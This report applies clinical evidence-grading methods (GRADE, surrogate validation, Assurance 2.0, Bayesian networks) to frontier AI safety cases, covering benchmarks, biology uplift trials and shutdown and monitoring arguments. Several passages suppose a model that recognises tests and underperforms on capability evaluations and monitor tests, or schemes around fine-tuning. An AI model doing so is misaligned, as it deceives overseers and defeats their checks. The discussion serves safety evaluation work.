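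Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on a drug had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Disturbed heart rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

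The extra heartbeats predicted death and the drugs suppressed them, but it didn't follow that suppressing them would save lives. The beats may have been mainly a sign of a damaged heart, and the drugs could themselves set off fatal rhythms. An AI developer can make the same mistake with a refusal benchmark. Models that refuse more test prompts may cause less harm overall, but training a model to refuse prompts in the benchmark's style will raise its score even if attackers, who word their requests differently, find it as useful as before.

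### How far to rate down

Guyatt and colleagues tell raters to name the outcome that matters, infer the effect on it from the surrogate, and lower their certainty rating. For example, one review team wanted to compare how two procedures for a narrowed heart valve affected patients' symptoms years later. No trial had measured those symptoms, but six trials with 458 patients had measured the area of the valve. The team listed the outcome in its evidence table as symptoms of heart failure, inferred from valve area. The areas differed by only 0.13 cm², with a confidence interval that included zero, so the team inferred little or no difference in symptoms. It rated the evidence very low because of indirectness, imprecision and inconsistency.

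Raters lower the rating by one or two levels, depending on how likely the real outcome is to change when the surrogate does. In advanced kidney disease, abnormal calcium and phosphate concentrations can lead to fractures and heart attacks. Early studies of new treatments measured only these concentrations, and Guyatt and colleagues would lower the rating by two levels because they are such a remote guide to fractures and heart attacks. Bone density is probably a better guide to fractures, so raters may take off only one level when a study measures that instead.

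A safety case could use the same wording. The developer would write "little or no added risk of a mass-casualty attack, inferred from a virology test" instead of reporting that a model scored poorly on the test, so readers would see how indirect the evidence is. Raters would still need evidence about how well the test predicts the harm to decide whether to lower the grade by one level or two.

### Two ways to validate a surrogate

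The statistician Ross Prentice proposed in 1989 that a valid surrogate should capture the whole effect of a treatment. Researchers can check this within a single trial by looking for four things:

- The treatment changes the surrogate.
- The treatment changes the real outcome.
- The surrogate predicts the real outcome.
- Among patients with the same surrogate result, those on the treatment and those on placebo have the same outcomes on average.

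The CAST drugs evidently failed the last condition, because they changed the risk of death through a mechanism that the count of extra heartbeats did not reflect.

Prentice's conditions concern the patients in one trial, but a guideline panel usually needs to predict a new drug's effect on survival from its effect on the surrogate. Researchers collect many past trials that measured both the surrogate and the real outcome, plot each trial's effect on one against its effect on the other, and see how closely the points follow a line. They usually summarize the fit with R², the share of the variation in effects on the real outcome that the effects on the surrogate account for. A high R² is evidence of trial-level surrogacy.

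*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) proves that neither property implies the other. Suppose that each point of improvement in the surrogate adds a month of life in half of all trials and takes a month away in the other half. The surrogate may capture the whole effect within every trial, as Prentice requires. But someone who knows only that a new drug improves the surrogate by three points can't tell whether it lengthens or shortens life.

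A surrogate can also predict the outcome across trials but fail Prentice's last condition within each one. Suppose that cancer drugs shrink tumours and lengthen life by two separate routes, and that stronger drugs do more of both. Shrinkage then predicts survival perfectly across trials, but within any one trial, patients on the drug outlive patients on placebo whose tumours are the same size.

### Releasing a change on evaluation results alone

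Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, considers a commercial version of the problem. A company changes a product that runs on a language model, for instance by rewriting the model's instructions, and an evaluation shows an improvement. The company must then decide whether to release the change immediately or first run an A/B test, a randomised experiment on its users.

Companies usually validate an evaluation by checking that its automated grader agrees with people, or that it ranks models as people would. Neither check shows whether product changes that improve the evaluation score also improve outcomes for users, which is what the company needs to know. This relationship is trial-level surrogacy, with each product change taking the place of a drug trial.

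Schultzberg's running example is a customer support agent. The evaluation grades whether its replies resolve customers' problems correctly. The real outcome is whether a problem stays resolved for seven days without help from a human. Let τ_S be a change's true effect on the evaluation and τ_Y its true effect on the outcome. The company sees neither. It sees only X, which is τ_S plus measurement error. The risk that the real effect has the wrong sign, given an observed gain of x, is

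P(τ_Y ≤ 0 | X = x)

If this risk is below a chosen limit, such as 5%, the company releases the change. If the probability that the change would help is below the limit, the company drops it. Otherwise, the company runs an experiment.

To estimate the risk, the company needs a log of past changes for which it measured both effects. Noise in these measurements makes the relationship look weaker than it is. In the example, the true effects on the evaluation have a variance of 4 between changes, and measurement error adds 1, so the real share of the observed variation is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. For the outcome, the true variance is 0.09 and error adds another 0.09, which gives a share of 0.5. If the true R² is 0.6, the company will observe about

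0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

A company that relied on the uncorrected R² of 0.24 might abandon a fairly good evaluation. Schultzberg's correction subtracts the known measurement error from the observed variances before calculating R².

The same figures show how large a gain the company should require. The average change improves the evaluation by 0.5 percentage points and the outcome by 0.05. The covariance of the true effects is √(0.6 × 4 × 0.09), or about 0.465. If the effects follow a normal distribution, the expected effect on the outcome after an observed gain of x is

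0.05 + (0.465/5) × (x − 0.5)

The variance around this prediction is 0.09 − 0.465²/5, so the standard deviation is about 0.216. For a wrong-sign risk of 5%, the prediction has to be 1.645 standard deviations above zero, which is 0.356. Solving for x gives 3.79, so the company needs a gain of about 3.8 percentage points, more than seven times the average, before it can skip the experiment.

| True R² | Gain needed for a 5% risk | Released at once | Dropped at once | Sent to an experiment |
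|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6.28 points | 0.5% | 0.1% | 99.4% |
| 0.6 | 3.79 points | 7.1% | 2.5% | 90.4% |
| 0.9 | 2.35 points | 20.3% | 11.1% | 68.6% |

Even an excellent surrogate would settle less than a third of cases in this example. The table also assumes that the company knows the true relationship. When Schultzberg simulated companies that had to estimate it from past changes, 20% ended up with a rule that broke the 5% limit if they had 100 past changes, and 6% did if they had 400.

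Other errors are harder to detect. An automated grader may be slightly worse at recognising good answers in the new version's style. In the example, a three-point drop in the grader's sensitivity turns a real gain of 2 points into an apparent loss of 0.25, and adding test items does not correct the error. Pooling different kinds of change can also mislead, because two groups can have a combined R² of 0.81 even when the surrogate and the outcome are unrelated within each group. Schultzberg considers comparisons between very different models the extreme case of this problem. A benchmark may therefore be useless for predicting the effect of one more round of safety training, even if stronger models do better on it.

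A release rule that lets changes with large gains skip experiments also stops the company from learning whether those gains are real. Schultzberg proposes testing a random sample of these changes anyway.

Schultzberg tried the method on 183 headline experiments from Upworthy, a website that randomly showed readers different headlines for the same article. A language model scored how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how often people clicked. Both measurements were fairly precise, but the corrected R² was only 0.023. To hold the risk at 10%, a new headline would have needed to gain 134 points on a 100-point scale, so the rule required an experiment in all 183 cases. Clearer headlines don't necessarily attract more clicks, so the result doesn't show that language model evaluations are poor surrogates in general. It does show that a precise measurement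 can be almost worthless as a surrogate, and that the rule requires experiments when this happens.

### Catastrophes leave no outcomes to compare

A developer worried about mass-casualty attacks has no log of past outcomes, and Schultzberg's noise formula shows that waiting for one would not help. Suppose that each release adds a risk of about 1 in 10,000, and that the standard deviation between releases is also 1 in 10,000. The true variance is then 10⁻⁸. But a single release either leads to an attack or does not, and chance adds a variance of about 10⁻⁴ to that result. Only about one part in 10,000 of the observed variance would reflect real differences in risk, so a true R² of 0.6 would appear as 0.00006. No realistic number of releases could correct for so much noise. The developer also cannot observe how many attacks would have happened without the model.

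Trial-level surrogacy can't be estimated for catastrophic harm, so raters have no statistical grounds for treating a benchmark as one of the better surrogates. By default, they should lower the strength of evidence by two levels when a benchmark score stands in for mass deaths. The alternative is to measure an outcome that is closer to the harm and happens often enough to count.

Incident records are closest to the real outcome, but the worst incidents are rare and their causes take a long time to establish. SecureBio notes that investigators needed years to work out what happened in the American anthrax letters case and in the attacks by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo.

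Near misses are more common than the harms themselves. For lesser harms, such as break-ins by AI agents, there may eventually be enough near misses to compare with evaluation results. But the count depends on how hard companies look and how much they disclose, and an amateur's foiled attempt may be a poor guide to what a competent group could do.

Uplift studies are the most practical substitute, because researchers can run them before anyone gets hurt and can include a control group.

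### Novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest uplift trial in a physical laboratory, which the research organisation Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to have either internet access only or internet access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters off. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks.

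Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed all three. OpenAI's o3, one of the models available to the AI group, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), which had a researcher on the trial. Anyone who took that benchmark score as a direct measure of what novices could do with the model would have been badly wrong. Biosecurity specialists and experienced forecasters also overestimated the success rates, predicting on average 27% with AI and 12% without.

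The result is weaker evidence of safety than it first appears, because so few people finished that the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a post hoc analysis of all the tasks pooled together, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This evidence is reassuring if a developer has defined meaningful uplift as a tripling, but raters should take off at least one level for imprecision if the threshold is a 50% increase.

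Some results also suggested that the models helped. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group, and they did so about six days sooner. More of the AI group than the control group got through each of 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. A yes-or-no outcome that almost nobody achieves can hide this kind of progress.

Hong and colleagues suggest two explanations for the gap between the benchmark and laboratory results. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice a wrong answer. Participants may also have used the models poorly, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. However, people who used the models more did no better at cell culture. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

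In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reexamined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks and found that the models had often given bad advice. Some observers had concluded that the real barrier was tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire only by doing the work. In the original analysis of the cloning task, 56 people in the AI group were counted as having requested the right DNA fragments, and only 12 of them succeeded. But many had also requested wrong fragments and used them. Only 29 had both the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt. Among these 29, the success rate at the bench could be as high as 41%, compared with 21% for all 56.

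People who chose correctly were probably more skilled than the rest, so the 41% may overstate how well novices in general would do. Still, choosing fragments is a task a computer can do, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found. The trial is therefore poor evidence that a 2026 model would not help novices.

No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study of computer tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. That is about three times the pooled laboratory estimate, so results from computer tasks evidently need to be adjusted down substantially before they can stand in for laboratory results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes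 a study that compared a pre-release model against internet access and recruited 527 usable teams of non-experts, so large pre-release uplift studies are possible, at least in some designs.

SecureBio hopes to connect the two levels of evidence by finding "correlates of uplift". The name comes from vaccine research, where scientists use antibody levels to estimate how well a vaccine will protect people. Researchers would identify where participants in a laboratory trial failed, find or write benchmark questions on those points, and check whether models that answer the questions better also help people more. Rodriguez and colleagues have done much of the first step.

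The remaining difficulty is collecting enough data. METR proposes a laboratory trial every six months to validate benchmarks. Schultzberg's simulated companies still often made mistakes with 100 pairs, and collecting that many would take 50 years at one model per trial. Testing several models in each trial would be much faster, and METR says that adding one is straightforward once the participants are in place. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than METR's figure of $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a well-known biology benchmark. Skilled staff were scarcer than money, since the trial took a team of four more than a year.

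Even a measure that correlated perfectly with laboratory uplift would still be a surrogate for attacks. Participants in the Active Site trial did not have to obtain materials or equip a laboratory, and they worked on separate tasks instead of one continuous project. If a developer cited the trial to show that a 2026 model adds little risk of mass deaths, the evidence would start at high certainty. It would then lose one level for imprecision, at least one for the difference between laboratory tasks and attacks, and another for the change of model. The trial would therefore provide very low certainty evidence for that claim, although it is probably the best experiment of its kind.

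### From a benchmark score to harm

The gap between benchmarks and reality also appears outside laboratories. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a trial in which people used language models to identify medical conditions. The models were right 95% of the time when given complete information in one prompt. People who consulted them in conversation were right 34% of the time, no better than people without a model.

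Raman and colleagues traced the loss of accuracy step by step. Accuracy fell to 83% when patients rather than doctors wrote the prompts, and to 64% when the exchange had several turns. A better benchmark could reproduce both losses. The final 30-point loss depended on what people did with the answers, which only a study of human decisions can measure. Raman and colleagues caution that the size of each loss relative to the others may differ in other settings, but their results suggest that better benchmarks alone can improve a surrogate only up to a point.

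In the medical and laboratory trials, the benchmarks exaggerated how much the models helped, which is the safer error for a claim about misuse. If a model does badly on a well-elicited virology test, it will probably help novices even less in a laboratory, so lowering the evidence grade by one level may be enough for a claim about laboratory uplift. This reasoning is now of little use for frontier models because, as METR points out, they outperform experts on most such tests. Refusal benchmarks tend to overstate safety, since attackers try prompts that a fixed list doesn't include.

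*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and finds that many rely on a "proxy of a proxy". A designer turns an idea such as toxicity into a set of prompts, then reduces the model's responses to a number. Each step can lose part of the original meaning, so halving a toxicity score need not halve the harm to users. Of the benchmarks, 79% mainly report pass or fail rates, which do not distinguish a rude reply from a lethal one, and 68% test only single exchanges. Only 38% ground their definitions or measures in an established framework, regulation or social standard. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and regard the exact counts as indicative.

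They also show how a developer could spell out the chain from score to harm. In their example, a model fails 0.6% of tests that try to make it reproduce copyrighted work. They multiply this rate by rough estimates of how many queries a year attempt this (1% of 3.6 million), how often a failure leads to legal action (0.2%) and the average damages ($31,591), which gives a liability of about $14,000 a year. If the average damages were $2.9 million, the liability would be over $1 million a year.

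Guyatt and colleagues leave such modelling of surrogates out of their core method because they expect it to add little rigour. That is reasonable in medicine, where researchers can usually run a trial that measures the real outcome. Modelling is more useful to a developer who will never have outcome data, because it at least shows which guess matters most.

Benchmarks also cannot safely replace one another. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one, R-Judge, a model reads records of agents' actions and labels each as safe or unsafe. The benchmark's main score, F1, gives no direct credit for recognising safe records. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 2 × 0.527/(1 + 0.527) = 0.69. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower.

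Three of the benchmarks rank the same 18 models differently. The small model Llama-3.1-8B came first on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, but on R-Judge it labelled 96% of the harmless records unsafe. Wang and colleagues object to using one score as a measure of an agent's general safety. They do not think the different rankings make any of the benchmarks invalid, because each measures something different.

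The audit by Wang and colleagues also suggests that a handful of uplift trials may be too few to validate a benchmark. The correlation between AgentHarm safety and the ability to recognise harmless records was −0.64 across the first seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but 0.02 across all 18. When they drew sets of seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative.

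### Accelerated approval and staged release

Drug regulators sometimes accept a surrogate that is not fully validated. Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has granted accelerated approval to drugs for serious diseases if they improve a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if the trial fails.

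Enforcement has been the weak point. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, based on the share of women who gave birth before 37 weeks, which was a surrogate for the health of newborns. The confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the FDA did not withdraw the drug until 2023. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval.

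A developer could release a model in stages on similar terms. Benchmarks and red teaming would justify a first release through the company's own interface, with strong safeguards and perhaps only to vetted users. An uplift trial would already be in progress. The developer would widen access or tighten the safeguards depending on the result, and the first permission would expire on a fixed date if no result had arrived. The developer would also randomly select some of the model versions that benchmarks had cleared and test them in a trial, as Schultzberg recommends for product changes.

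METR's proposal for twice-yearly trials has much the same structure and applies only to releases that a developer can meaningfully reverse. A company can tighten the filters on a model it hosts, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. METR accepts that a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely, but not if the stakes during that time are too high.

The comparison with drugs is imperfect even for a model that a company can withdraw. Patients who take a drug on accelerated approval have a serious disease and may benefit from getting it early, while the victims of misuse gain nothing from an early release and have not agreed to the risk. A confirmatory drug trial can measure the real outcome, but an uplift trial can confirm only that benchmark scores predict laboratory performance. Staged release would therefore not reduce the uncertainty about whether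 laboratory performance predicts attacks.

Trials are also slow relative to model releases. Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running, so a developer would need to add new versions to the trial as they appeared or accept indirect evidence. METR also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, since recent filters for chemical and biological misuse probably took months to develop. A company with a finished filter could switch it on within days of a bad result, whereas the FDA took more than three years to act on Makena.

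## Combining ratings across a whole argument

After rating each piece of evidence, a developer still has to decide how certain the main claim is. GRADE has a simple rule for the equivalent step in medicine, but it works only because medical outcomes do not depend on one another the way the claims in a safety case do.

### The lowest-rating rule

A guideline panel gives each recommendation one overall certainty rating, usually the lowest among its critical outcomes. Schünemann and colleagues give the example of a treatment that clears bacteria from the gut in patients on ventilators. Good trials suggest that it prevents infections and probably deaths, but there is only low-certainty evidence on whether it leads to antibiotic resistance. The overall certainty is low if the panel considers resistance critical, but high if it considers resistance important but not critical.

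An outcome can also stop being critical once the panel has seen the results. High-certainty evidence shows that statins prevent heart attacks and strokes in people at high risk of heart disease, and that serious side effects are unusual and reversible. The evidence on deaths from heart disease has only moderate certainty. A panel would recommend statins anyway, as long as they are very unlikely to increase deaths, so Schünemann and colleagues would rate the overall certainty as high. CDC's *Chapter 10*, guidance from the US public health agency for its vaccine advisers, allows similar changes but does not let the overall certainty exceed the certainty about a critical harm.

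### When claims depend on one another

When a medical panel is assessing an antibiotic, doubts about resistance do not weaken the evidence on infections, so the panel can consider the two outcomes side by side. A safety case is more like a tree, whose leaves are the claims that rest directly on evidence. If the argument needs five claims, it fails if any one of them is false.

Suppose that each of the five claims has a 95% probability of being true. If they are independent, the probability that all five are true is

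0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

If they are not independent, the developer can be sure only of the figure that comes from adding up the doubts:

1 − (5 × 0.05) = 0.75

Suppose an argument needs five claims, each 95% likely to be true. The probability that all five are true is lowest when no two are ever false together. It is highest, at 95%, when all five are false together or not at all. The lowest-rating rule also gives 95%, so it is as optimistic as possible for a chain of necessary claims. GRADE does not attach probabilities to its levels, but if "high" meant 95%, an argument that needed 14 independent claims would probably contain a false one even if every claim were rated high. The model might still be safe, but the developer would not have shown it.

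Some arguments have a second line of defence. A developer might argue that a model cannot carry out an attack, and that monitoring would stop the attack even if the model could. If each line has a 10% chance of failing and the two are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. But a model that recognises tests might underperform on the capability evaluation and also hold back when evaluators test the monitor. If a shared flaw like this is the only way either line could fail, the chance that both fail is 10%, the same as with one line alone.

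Assuming independence is therefore fairly safe for a chain of necessary claims, where the calculated doubt is close to the worst case, but dangerous for separate lines of argument, where the true doubt could be ten times the calculated figure.

### Assurance 2.0

Safety engineers have several methods for judging a whole argument, and one of the most developed is Assurance 2.0 (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020). *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a published template for arguing that a model lacks the ability to cause serious harm through cyberattacks.

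The method has three stages. The developer first builds a positive case, in which strong evidence supports the leaves and the main claim follows logically if the leaves are true. To close gaps in the logic, the developer states the assumption behind each step as a "side-claim". People then search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail, and the developer tries to resolve them. Finally, someone assesses the doubts that remain and decides whether to accept them.

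The developer calculates probabilities only after checking the logic. Barrett and colleagues calculated them for a small part of the cyber argument, the claim that the company would detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days. They made up the probabilities to illustrate the method.

| Claim | Probability given the evidence | Probability that the side-claim holds | Product |
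|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Staff update the safety case within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| The company takes the model offline within one day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

A further side-claim, that the three steps follow one another without delay, has a probability of 0.8. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 × 0.8, or about 0.17. The seven separate doubts add up to 1.5, so the guaranteed minimum confidence is zero if we don't assume independence. To reach 95% by either method, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven elements, which are only a fragment of the whole case.

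Barrett and colleagues conclude that such numbers are hard to justify, especially for claims about the future. The calculation also penalises thoroughness, because writing down another uncertain assumption always lowers the result, even if the argument already relied on it. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors raise the figure by hand to compensate, but that makes it more subjective.

The numbers are more useful for comparisons. Resolving the main doubt about monitoring would raise the 0.6 to 0.85 and overall confidence from 0.17 to 0.25. Resolving the main doubt about the shutdown would raise the 0.8 to 0.9 and overall confidence to only 0.20. Monitoring therefore deserves attention first, and this conclusion depends less on the exact probabilities than the 0.17 does.

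Most of the practitioners interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) distrusted these calculations. According to Barrett and colleagues, 13 of the 19 had a negative view of quantitative methods, one had a positive view, and five had no clear opinion.

### A Delphi panel of language models

Someone also has to supply the probabilities. In the Delphi method, experts make estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own. Barrett and colleagues had no access to human experts, so they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and gave each copy one of 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst.

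In each round, every copy gave a probability for the same event. The process stopped when the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. The final estimate was an average that gave more weight to copies whose answers had varied less between rounds.

Barrett and colleagues first tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all about events after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasters, meaning its probabilities more closely matched how often the events happened. They then asked it about eight defeaters listed in the cyber template. It gave seven of them a 62% to 73% probability of holding, including that serious attacks may stay undisclosed and that developers have reasons not to shut a model down. It gave the eighth, that models would scheme to get around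 fine-tuning, a probability of 19%.

If the eight defeaters were independent, the chance that none of them holds would be about 1 in 3,700. The template as written could hardly support a release, though Barrett and colleagues expect more work to remove or reduce most of the defeaters.

Barrett and colleagues ran the panel ten times, and its estimates for each defeater had a standard deviation of only 4 to 7 percentage points. They see this consistency as an advantage because outsiders can reproduce the numbers. But 50 copies of one model share the same training and are likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 independent experts. The Metaculus test doesn't establish that the estimates are accurate either, because its questions had definite answers within months, while nobody may ever learn how many serious attacks stayed secret.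 A newer model might forecast better, but raters would still need to see the evidence behind its estimate, as GRADE requires for human experts.

### Confirmation measures

A claim can look well supported because people already believed it before the test. Confirmation measures separate what the evidence adds from that prior belief. The rater writes down the claim and a rival claim, usually that the first is false, and estimates how likely the evidence would be under each. The idea goes back to the wartime codebreaking of Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who used the logarithm of the ratio between the two likelihoods. Kaur's likelihood ratio for clean test runs applies the same idea.

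Bloomfield and Rushby also describe a popular measure by Kemeny and Oppenheim:

[P(E | C) − P(E | not C)] / [P(E | C) + P(E | not C)]

The measure of how strongly evidence favours one claim over another runs from −1 to 1, and at zero the evidence does not help to decide between them. Suppose that raters are 90% sure that a model cannot plan a certain attack, and the model then fails a test of this ability. A model without the ability would fail 95% of the time, but because the elicitation was weak, a model with the ability would still fail 60% of the time. The measure is (0.95 − 0.60)/(0.95 + 0.60), or 0.23, and the result raises the raters' confidence only from 90% to 93%. If better elicitation reduced the 60% to 10%, the measure would be 0.81 and their confidence would rise to 99%. If a safety case reported only the 93%, readers could not tell how little the test had contributed.

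Evidence can also score zero. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a test oracle (a program that judges whether another program's output is correct) that performed well on an earlier version of a system. Without evidence about what has changed, this record is equally likely whether or not the oracle works on the new version. A developer who reuses last year's monitor on a new model has the same problem.

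The measures also help in deciding whether to run a second test. A second test adds the most evidence when its result, given the first result, would be unlikely if the claim were false. A second benchmark with the same style of prompt and the same weak elicitation adds almost nothing, because a model that failed the first would probably fail the second whether or not the claim is true.

Raters still have to estimate the likelihoods, and Bloomfield and Rushby do not set a threshold for how much confirmation is enough. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) uses the method but gives its judgements in words, partly because the likelihoods are so subjective.

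### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network can represent what claims have in common. The analyst draws a node for each claim or condition and an arrow from each node to those it affects. For every node, the analyst fills in a table with the probability that it is true, given each combination of true and false values for the nodes that feed into it. Software uses the tables to calculate the probability of the main claim, and recalculates it when someone learns that a particular node is true or false.

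For the two lines of argument with 10% doubt each, a simple network would add a node for the model recognising tests. Suppose there is a 2% chance that it does so in a way that defeats both lines. The remaining doubt in each line is separate, so each fails with probability r when the shared flaw is absent:

0.02 + 0.98r = 0.10, so r ≈ 0.082

The chance that both lines fail is then

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082² ≈ 0.027

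The shared flaw accounts for a fifth of the doubt in each line of evidence, but it raises the chance that both lines fail from 1% to 2.7%.

Medicine has a precedent for this approach. Stewart, Higgins and colleagues (2015), in *The Use of Bayesian Networks to Assess the Quality of Evidence*, built a network that partly automates GRADE. Reviewers answer a checklist of questions, such as whether the researchers concealed which group the next patient would join. The network uses the answers to calculate the probability of no, serious or very serious limitations in areas such as risk of bias, and then the probability of each of GRADE's four ratings. For a hypothetical review of fifteen large trials with only minor problems, it gave a 90% probability of a high-certainty rating.

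The network can account for small doubts that a human rater might ignore. In another hypothetical review, no single problem was more likely than not to justify rating down, so a rater who made five yes-or-no decisions might have left the evidence rated high. The network combined the doubts and rated the evidence between high and moderate.

On 13 outcomes from four published reviews, the network's ratings agreed well with those of the original reviewers (a kappa of 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). With so few outcomes, the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.38 to 0.99. Stewart and colleagues admit that the probabilities in their tables are "reasonably arbitrary". The network also treats an unclear answer about risk of bias as if there were no problem. That would be the wrong default for a safety case, though it is easy to change.

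This network rates one body of evidence at a time, and a network for a whole safety case would be much harder to fill in. A claim that depends on five others needs a table of 2⁵ = 32 probabilities, and most of the probabilities would be guesses because AI lacks the decades of research on bias that medicine has. Barrett and colleagues also cite a review by Graydon and Holloway, who found that supporters of quantitative methods usually illustrate them with examples instead of testing whether they work, and that some methods can give implausible results. A small network for one suspected shared flaw is probably still worthwhile.

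### Recording defeaters

Developers can also record doubts without turning them into numbers. Barrett and colleagues describe three types of defeater:

- A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false. For example, some past cyberattacks went undetected for weeks, which counts against the claim that monitoring detects every new kind within a day.
- An undermining defeater is a fault in the evidence, such as an incomplete record of past attacks.
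- An undercutting defeater is a reason why sound evidence may not support the claim. A company may pass a shutdown drill but hesitate to shut down a profitable model in a real emergency.

In these terms, risk of bias in GRADE is an undermining defeater and indirectness is an undercutting one. GRADE raters lower the rating by a level or two and continue the assessment. Assurance 2.0 is stricter, because an unresolved defeater leaves the claim and all the claims above it in the argument unsupported. The developer has to refute the defeater, change the system or the argument, or have someone formally accept the remaining risk.

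People who write a safety case usually want it to succeed, so they are badly placed to find its defeaters. Barrett and colleagues recommend that the argument be criticised first by the team itself, then by colleagues who did not work on it, and finally by outsiders, with revisions after each round. They compare the outsiders to prosecutors, whose bias offsets that of the defence. Outside reviewers of one missile defence system found that it could launch by accident, and someone involved attributed the discovery to the reviewers' not wanting to confirm that the system was safe.

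Some engineers summarise progress by counting the defeaters (reasons to doubt the argument) they have resolved. In the notation that Diemert and colleagues describe, 6|8 means that a team has resolved six of eight. A fatal flaw and a minor doubt count equally, and a team that stops looking for defeaters early can reach a perfect score. A list of the defeaters and what the team did about each is more useful than the total.

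### The criticism from safety engineering

In March 2026, Feakins, Habli and Morgan argued in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI alignment researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case but neglected much of the practice. Engineers start a safety case when they start designing a system and maintain it until they retire the system. They identify and log hazards, record what they did about each, and name a person who accepts the remaining risk. Most AI safety cases start with a finished model and rely on tests that found nothing dangerous. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not merely because they did not crash in tests.

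They also find faults in the arguments themselves. In the cyber template, the claim that the model poses no risk of novel attacks rests on evidence with no argument to connect the two. The objection is fair, but the gap can be filled. Barrett and colleagues wrote out the missing steps for the same claim, which exposed assumptions, such as an immediate shutdown, that reviewers could then dispute.

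Anthropic's decision to leave out part of Mythos 5's training supports the criticism about development. If a safety case had covered training, Anthropic would have had to record that decision as a possible hazard and explain why it was acceptable.

The appeal to established practice is weaker than it sounds, however. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges the lack of robust evidence that safety cases work, as do Buhl and colleagues. It also cites the loss of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, over Afghanistan in 2006, after which the official review found that safety cases can degenerate into paperwork. By GRADE's standards, a long tradition supported by expert opinion would be very low certainty evidence at best.

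Aircraft engineers can also often predict from a design how a part will behave, whereas AI developers usually have to test a model to find out what its training did. AI safety cases will therefore have to rely on evaluations more than Feakins and colleagues would like. Their recommendations on hazard identification and record-keeping are still worth adopting, because they are cheap compared with training a frontier model and address an omission that rating the test results could not correct.

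### Where clinical ratings fit

GRADE is most useful at the leaves of the tree. In the shutdown example, the evidence that the company can take the model offline within a day is a successful test of its emergency protocol. A rater could start this evidence at high, then lower it one level because the company ran only one test and another because no revenue was at stake, for a final rating of low. Someone who disagrees can dispute either deduction, whereas a bare probability of 0.8 would not show them which judgments to dispute.

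GRADE does not rate the inference from the evidence to the main claim. Indirectness covers part of the gap, but some assumptions are not properties of any study, such as the assumption that three steps follow one another without delay, or that a model which fails a set of tasks cannot help with an attack in some other way. A developer could give each assumption its own row in the evidence table, with a rating and reasons, much as Assurance 2.0 does with side-claims.

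The overall rating should be no higher than the lowest rating among the claims and assumptions the argument depends on, and it seems reasonable to lower it one more level when there are separate doubts about several of them. A second line of argument should raise the rating only if the developer has looked for flaws that would defeat both lines and has evidence that such flaws are absent.

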